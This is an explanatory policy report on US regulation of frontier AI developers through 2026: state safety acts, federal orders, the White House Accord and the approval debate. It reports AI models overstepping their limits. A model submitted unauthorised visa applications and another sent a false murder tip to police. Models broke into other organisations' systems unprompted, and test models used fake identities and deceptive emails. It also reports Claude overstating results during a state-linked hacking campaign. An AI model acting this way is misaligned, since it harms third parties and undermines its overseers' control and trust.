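# The case for regulating frontier AI developers in the United States since 2025: liability, safety and national security

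## What law already governs frontier AI developers in the United States?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. As of December 2026, no federal statute sets safety rules for the models these companies build. Nor does any federal law require them to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) pointed out in September. State law mainly governs these developers instead. Tort law lets people who have suffered wrongful harm sue for compensation, and three recent statutes in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

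Since 2025, the heads of several of these companies have called for binding rules on their industry, while the Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments and existing law. In September 2026, President Trump announced that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development. The next day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, attacked him for the lack of comprehensive federal regulation, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

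### Which models and companies count

The California, New York and Illinois acts all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). This threshold is fixed, whereas in ordinary speech the term refers to whichever models are currently among the best. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and engineers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are steps on numbers with a decimal point. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. The count includes any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The acts define a frontier developer as anyone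 who has trained such a model or has started to.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody knows exactly what that is until the model exists, whereas a company has to budget its computing power in advance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, comes close to stating this reason for using compute to decide which developers a law covers. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute meets the first two criteria well and the third passably.

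Training compute is still only a proxy for capability. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties in the three acts would not apply to that model. California's legislators acknowledged this in a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

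The second threshold is revenue. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The stated purpose in SB 53 is to avoid burdening smaller firms. An earlier version set the figure at $100 million, and the sponsors raised it in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York first defined its large developers by compute and then switched to revenue, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as a narrowing of the law. Although revenue roughly indicates whether a company can afford a compliance department, it is a poor measure of danger, since a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a model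 as capable as anyone's.

### Three tools, and one attack

If someone used a frontier model to break into a power company's control systems and a city lost power for several days, the attacker would have committed a crime under existing federal law. It is harder to decide what the law should require of the company that built the model, and governments have three quite different tools for that.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power company, the company, or a patient whose ventilator stopped, can sue the developer in a state court, which decides whether the developer must pay. No official needs to have understood the model beforehand. The prospect of paying is supposed to make developers careful, and it gives them a reason to use what they know about their own models, which is usually more than a regulator knows. The practical weakness is that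 the plaintiff has to trace the attack to the model, persuade the court that the developer is responsible for what the criminal did with it, and find a defendant with enough money to cover the loss.

Safety regulation applies before harm occurs. A statute could require the developer to test whether the model can break into industrial control systems, add safeguards if it can, let an outside body check the results, and withhold the model if the safeguards fail. A transparency law, the mildest version, requires the developer to publish its safety plan and report incidents but lets the developer choose the level of safety.

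National-security powers mostly govern who gets the technology and on what terms the government buys it. Under export controls, the Commerce Department can refuse a licence to ship advanced chips abroad, which makes it harder for a hostile state to train a model of this kind. Procurement rules let a federal agency set security conditions for the AI it buys, or decline to buy from a given company. Export controls might have slowed the attackers if they were a foreign military unit running its own model, but would have had no effect on a man in Ohio with an ordinary subscription. Against him, procurement rules would have protected the government's own computers but not those of a private power company.

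So the tools do not substitute well for one another. Some participants in this debate favour strict liability for developers but oppose pre-release testing, and some want tight chip controls but no domestic rules.

### The three state acts

California was first, with Governor Newsom signing SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The state then rewrote it to resemble California's law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final signature to March 27, 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Long passages of the three laws are identical, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) note that the Illinois legislature largely modelled its bill on the other two.

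All three concern "catastrophic risk", narrowly defined as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

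A large developer's central duty is to publish a safety plan, which the acts call a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the plan every year and, when it releases a new frontier model, publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Every few months it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions, but they too must report incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic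 risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plan and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that one occurred | 72 hours from having facts to support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
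| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

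None of this amounts to a safety standard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that an earlier version of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", and the enacted text keeps that design. The acts instead require a large developer to comply with the plan it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. But the company writes the plan and can later weaken it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

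The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The main penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident has broken the law but faces no fine under those clauses. Holding developers to their own promises in this way probably relies more on embarrassment, and on the evidence a broken promise would provide in a later lawsuit, than on fines.

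New York and Illinois each added to the California model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the new office's costs. It also lets that office write rules, including further reporting requirements, so New York can tighten parts of its law without a new vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar filing and fee, and from 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

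California considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from SB 53 before it passed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois version the first mandate for safety audits of frontier models, which is a generous description. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and say whether it has substantially complied with the act's planning and publication duties. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe, so a company that fully follows a lax plan could pass.

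The attack on the power company might well cause more than $1 billion in damage. But if a person directed the intrusion and used the model as a skilled assistant, the cyberattack clause does not apply, because it covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. The acts cover expert help with biological weapons but not with hacking. The developer would probably have no duty under any of the three acts to report the attack or to have planned for it. If the attacker had instead given the model a goal and left it to work alone for a weekend, the clause probably would apply. None of the acts defines "meaningful", and its interpretation could matter a good deal as models come to need less supervision.

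The reporting rules have similar gaps. A theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to tell any of the three states. A loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury. But a separate category covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

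MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the attorneys general can enforce these statutes and that there is no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue over a violation itself. California does let employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. All three acts leave other legal duties and remedies intact, so the victims of the blackout could still bring an ordinary tort claim.

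Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have essentially created a national framework. This seems about right for disclosure of what companies say they do, since a plan published for one state can be read in all fifty, and few developers would want to withdraw from any of the three.

### California's laws on independent evaluation

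On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two more bills, both about the people who check AI systems. Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' report, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The report quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the bills' authors, as saying that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework".

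SB 813 creates a state credential for AI auditors. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The criteria must cover technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies being audited. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers need not hire such an organisation, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary. The incentive is modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a developer can show the jury that an audit took place under the recognised standards, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

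The companion law, AB 1405, is compulsory, but it applies to auditors. According to the official digest on CalMatters, the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their records for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of that audit.

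Regulating auditors before requiring audits makes sense as groundwork, because a mandate achieves little if nobody is competent to carry it out. Newsom seems to have reasoned similarly. On September 18 he issued an executive order that, according to Mondaq, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and he gave a group of experts two months to recommend stronger laws. Random Lengths News lists the ideas under study, which include placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, having them check the safety plans that SB 53 requires, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models. Another idea is to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Any of these ideas that would bind developers needs legislation.

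### What the federal government can do now

The federal body most directly concerned with frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. Its staff test advanced models for capabilities such as hacking or helping with biological and chemical weapons, evaluate foreign models, and work with companies on guidelines.

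CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. No statute empowers CAISI to demand a model for testing, delay a release or fine a developer. An executive order can redirect its work but cannot create legal powers that Congress has not granted. In the power-company case, CAISI could have measured the model's hacking skills before release if the developer had offered access, and could have warned the developer about what it found, but the developer would still have decided whether to release the model.

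The survival of the state acts also depends on Congress, because federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject altogether, even if it sets no federal rules of its own.

The state acts include provisions for a future federal law. California and New York may each accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. Illinois will do so only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. California's SB 53 also states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

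## What does the Trump administration prefer, and what are its reasons?

The Trump administration says it prefers light-touch oversight of frontier AI, relying on voluntary commitments and existing law and adding few new mandates. Its policy documents have taken this position fairly consistently since January 2025, but it has not consistently acted on it. In June 2026 a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to take two models offline, and by October White House officials were telling every developer that reporting incidents was "not optional".

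### The policy before June 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, using the threshold of 10^26 operations that the three state acts later adopted. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Vice President JD Vance explained the reasoning at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

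The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, turned this attitude into more than 90 proposed measures. Most of them concerned growth, such as repealing federal rules that hinder AI and speeding up permits for data centres. But the plan also addressed AI's dangers. It gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, and called for research into how models work and how to control them. It also proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. That requirement would be binding, but on laboratories rather than AI companies.

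In March 2026 the White House published its legislative recommendations to Congress, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Much of the document deals with matters other than frontier models, including child safety, copyright, free speech, fraud and the effect of data centres on household electricity bills. On frontier models, Fox News reported, the White House asked Congress to ensure that federal agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do and what that means for national security. This would not give the agencies any power to act on what they learned. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists two further aims: avoiding new regulatory bodies and preempting state AI laws. In a December 2025 order, Trump had already told officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws (Federal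 Register, 2025).

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's Mythos model unsettled this policy. The company withheld it from general release in spring 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

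Officials drafted an order that set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release, and the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's "AI czar" until March and still advises Trump, had phoned the president that morning. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that Sacks passed on industry worries that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing regime. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Others in his coalition wanted to go much further, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing mandatory.

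Trump signed a milder version on June 2. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final text allowed the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. So did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, although he told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Newsday).

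The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it directs agencies to defend their own computers. Section 3 creates the review of models, which works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
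2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
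5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses, since the order gives nobody the power to stop it.

The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, although press reports usually describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' head start may last, so a participating company could wait much longer than a month before selling the model to ordinary customers. The order also sets no standard that a model must meet. If reviewers found during the 30 days that a model could shut down power stations, the order does not specify what they should do next or require the developer to fix the problem.

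The review also tests only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not meet the order's definition. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security, and that broader AI safety was a lower priority.

### What happened at the 60-day deadline

Officials had until August 1 to finish the classified tests and design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete, but it would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the tests but not the framework itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

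The next day White House staff presented the final version to a group that included those three companies, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, and that the companies have been working largely from memory since. One source said the framework's definition of a frontier model amounts to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

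What is publicly known about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is odd because a developer cannot withdraw an open model after release, as it can a closed one. During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

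The limit on employees could be the most demanding part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that many earlier proposals had overlooked the risks of companies using unreleased models internally. The three state acts require large developers to explain how they manage those risks, but not to stop using the models.

Few people outside the meetings liked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for less regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer models that appeared to have the government's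 approval.

### Approval in practice

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to Mythos or a related model, Fable. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

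The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security, an online law journal, inferred that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls after his department reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands.

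The letter did not legally contradict the June order, because the order's disclaimer covers only what its own section on model releases authorises, and another clause preserves each agency's existing powers. The disclaimer therefore gives developers much less protection than it first seems to.

The administration treated OpenAI more gently. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". In July the administration cleared a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait, so the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes too far in arguing that this "formalised" government approval of frontier releases. Still, a company that has just seen a competitor take two models offline because of a government letter has good reason to agree to the next request.

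The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political position. It argued that the government may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. Outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some in the technology industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation.

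Observers disagree about how much had changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the June order and a national-security memorandum of June 6 as signs of a more cautious stance. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* finds continuity instead, arguing that the administration has always preferred broad executive discretion to ordinary rules. The second reading explains more, because it accounts for both the revocation of Biden's reporting duties and the letter to Anthropic, whereas a simple dislike of regulation accounts only for the revocation.

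### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump unveiled a one-page agreement titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some coverage calls it by only one half of that title. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and several others attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

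The companies promised four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that break into systems unprompted. An internal team would check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator would then assess it, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

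On paper, the Accord's audit commitment goes further than California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit. But the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor and methods. Nothing in the Accord is legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might conceivably face a complaint for deceiving consumers, but only under older law. Although the administration had spent 20 months arguing against mandates, it accepted in the Accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", a line quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

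The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where they legally can, so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In early October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. A month later PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about CAISSI's independence.

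On December 3 the task force and the signatories set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by the end of the month each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but the Accord remains nonbinding, as noted in a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

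### The October instruction on incidents

The secret framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, which became awkward almost immediately. In early October Anthropic told the government about unauthorised actions by its models. One model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Separately, police in Philadelphia said they had received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model.

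On October 9 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded with a statement to the whole industry, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. They said the process "is not optional" and is "a critical national security obligation".

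The instruction almost certainly has no legal force of its own. Officials need a statute or a contract to impose a duty on private companies, and the statement cites no statute and no penalty. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the frontier companies, presumably the Accord. But the Accord's commitments, as the press reported them, do not include disclosing incidents, and a court could not enforce them anyway. The statement also does not define "incident", so a company could not be sure whether a model's failed attempt to log in to somebody else's server would count.

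A company would still be unwise to ignore it. The task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, and a Pentagon undersecretary. The June order also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. How far this threatens developers is uncertain, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional intrusion, and a developer whose AI is used this way may not have intended one.

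### Does existing law suffice?

In September, when company leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown, Sacks replied that they could simply slow down. In a post reproduced in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he wrote that a developer needs no permission from Washington to delay its own model, and that product liability law already applies if the model causes harm. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a preference for liability over an approval regime. That preference fits the March recommendations, which would leave AI to existing agencies.

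Any laboratory can slow down alone, as Sacks says, but it would fall behind rivals that carried on, so this is little help to a company that thinks the entire industry is moving too fast. Liability could discipline developers to some extent, but the White House has asked Congress to stop states from penalising them for other people's misuse of their models. It is hard to rely on state liability law while also asking Congress to narrow it.

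The letter to Anthropic is probably the best available test of whether existing powers are enough. They worked in that the models went offline the same day. But export law restricts access by nationality, which has very little to do with whether a model is safe, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. A statute written for the purpose could have let officials demand that the company fix a particular weakness, and required those officials to give their reasons and answer to a court. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May, before the letter, that without a settled process the government would still intervene, but through back channels and on terms that it set case by case.

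### Would approval create queues?

Sacks made his best-known objection in August 2026, after Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait to renew their driving licences. He predicted that "all these models are gonna get lined up in a queue" for testing, and added that the FDA and the aviation regulator take years to approve new products. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) has the full quotation, in which he also accuses the companies of regulatory capture.

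Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, 30-day reviews would put about two models under review at any given time, while the 90-day reviews in the May draft would have put about six. A well-staffed office could handle two, but six might well be too many for CAISI, whose capacity Frazier and Rozenshtein also question.

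The worry is reasonable, but it is mostly about staffing and deadlines, and legislators can address both. In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees to pay for more FDA reviewers, with target dates for decisions, and reviews became considerably faster. A statute on AI could go further and let a developer release its model if the reviewers ran out of time, though some models would then go out without a finished review.

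Dean Ball, who was a White House adviser until August 2025, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that delay is expensive even without a queue. A developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of waiting shortens that period. This seems correct, but it is partly an argument against voluntary review, under which a company that takes part releases its model later than a rival that declines. If every American frontier developer faced the same wait, none would lose ground to the others, though all of them might lose some to Chinese companies, which Sacks estimates are only six to nine months behind.

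### Will rules written now be wrong?

Ball also warns that a safety standard could become irrelevant within months of its publication. The state laws offer some support for this. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Axios reported in September that none of the state laws covered the incident. Legislators had tried to anticipate how a model might escape control, but they did not foresee the first well-known case.

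This objection applies much more strongly to a statute that fixes technical details than to one that sets up a process and lets an agency revise them. The June order takes the second approach by leaving the threshold for covered models to the NSA's director. But flexible rules give officials more discretion, which can lead to the unknowable standards Cato complains about. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals would limit this problem, though it would make the process somewhat slower and less secret.

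Waiting has risks too. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the choice is between carefully thought out rules now and panicked ones after a disaster. They may be too confident that rules written now would be careful. But they predicted in May that a White House without a process would improvise under pressure, and Anthropic received its letter within three weeks.

Since Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, Sacks has put more weight on a different danger. He expects them to create a federal department that must approve every frontier model, and he thinks its officials would use that power to suppress "disinformation" and dissent. An agency that can withhold approval for vague reasons could pressure a company over what its model tells people. Congress could reduce the risk by restricting reviewers to listed hazards, such as help with weapons or hacking, and by giving developers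 a right to go to court. The present arrangement has an unpublished framework and undefined terms, so it offers less protection against this kind of abuse than a carefully drafted statute would.

### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Vance said in Paris in 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". In May 2025 Sacks accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but said that people were hyping them beyond any evidence. In June 2026 he called AI "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

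This argument has some merit, because no AI system has caused anything close to a catastrophe as the state acts define it. The incidents of 2026 also look less alarming in detail. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July tests of two frontier models, including fake identities and deceptive emails. But it had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards, and it traced all 19 actions to a few related behaviours, Nolan reported.

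However, these incidents are evidence that developers might lose control of their models, which Sacks doubted in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that a model broke into another organisation's systems during testing. The damage was small, but nobody had told the models to attack those targets. In June, Sacks described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", which is hard to reconcile with the view that there is very little evidence of danger. If a government waits for proof of catastrophe instead of acting on evidence of behaviour that could lead to one, it will act too late to prevent the catastrophe that provides the proof.

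Sacks added in June that the administration was open to evidence and would act if there turned out to be a problem. Four months later the officials in charge of AI policy told developers that failure to take responsibility for their models "will not be tolerated", which suggests that they, at least, think there is a problem.

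## Why did AI company leaders begin asking for binding safety rules?

The heads of the largest AI companies asked for much less in 2025 than they do now. On May 8, 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. This reversed his position from 2023, when he had urged senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. Four weeks after Altman's testimony, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He wanted Congress to pass a transparency law instead, but did not ask for anyone to have the power to stop a release.

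Amodei then changed his position on both binding rules and the pace of development. In June 2026, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right request while nobody knew what form the risks would take, because a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, including government power to block dangerous models. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still considered a slowdown impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless. But on September 12, he published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

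Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match one of Amodei's commitments, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. His post did not mention government approval, the idea he had rejected in 2025, but OpenAI had called for mandatory oversight three days earlier, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed work. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right". Musk's position has changed least of the four. He had already signed a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months, which Altman and Amodei did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

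### Evidence from before the summer of 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, its main AI model, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days investigating it and closed the accounts. It did not name the victims or estimate the damage.

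This episode is good evidence that a capable group could get around the safeguards on a commercial model and use it to carry out most of an attack. Claude was doing what the hackers asked, so the episode does not show that models act against their users' wishes. Claude also sometimes claimed results it had not achieved, which made it less reliable for hacking than the 80 to 90% figure suggests. Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

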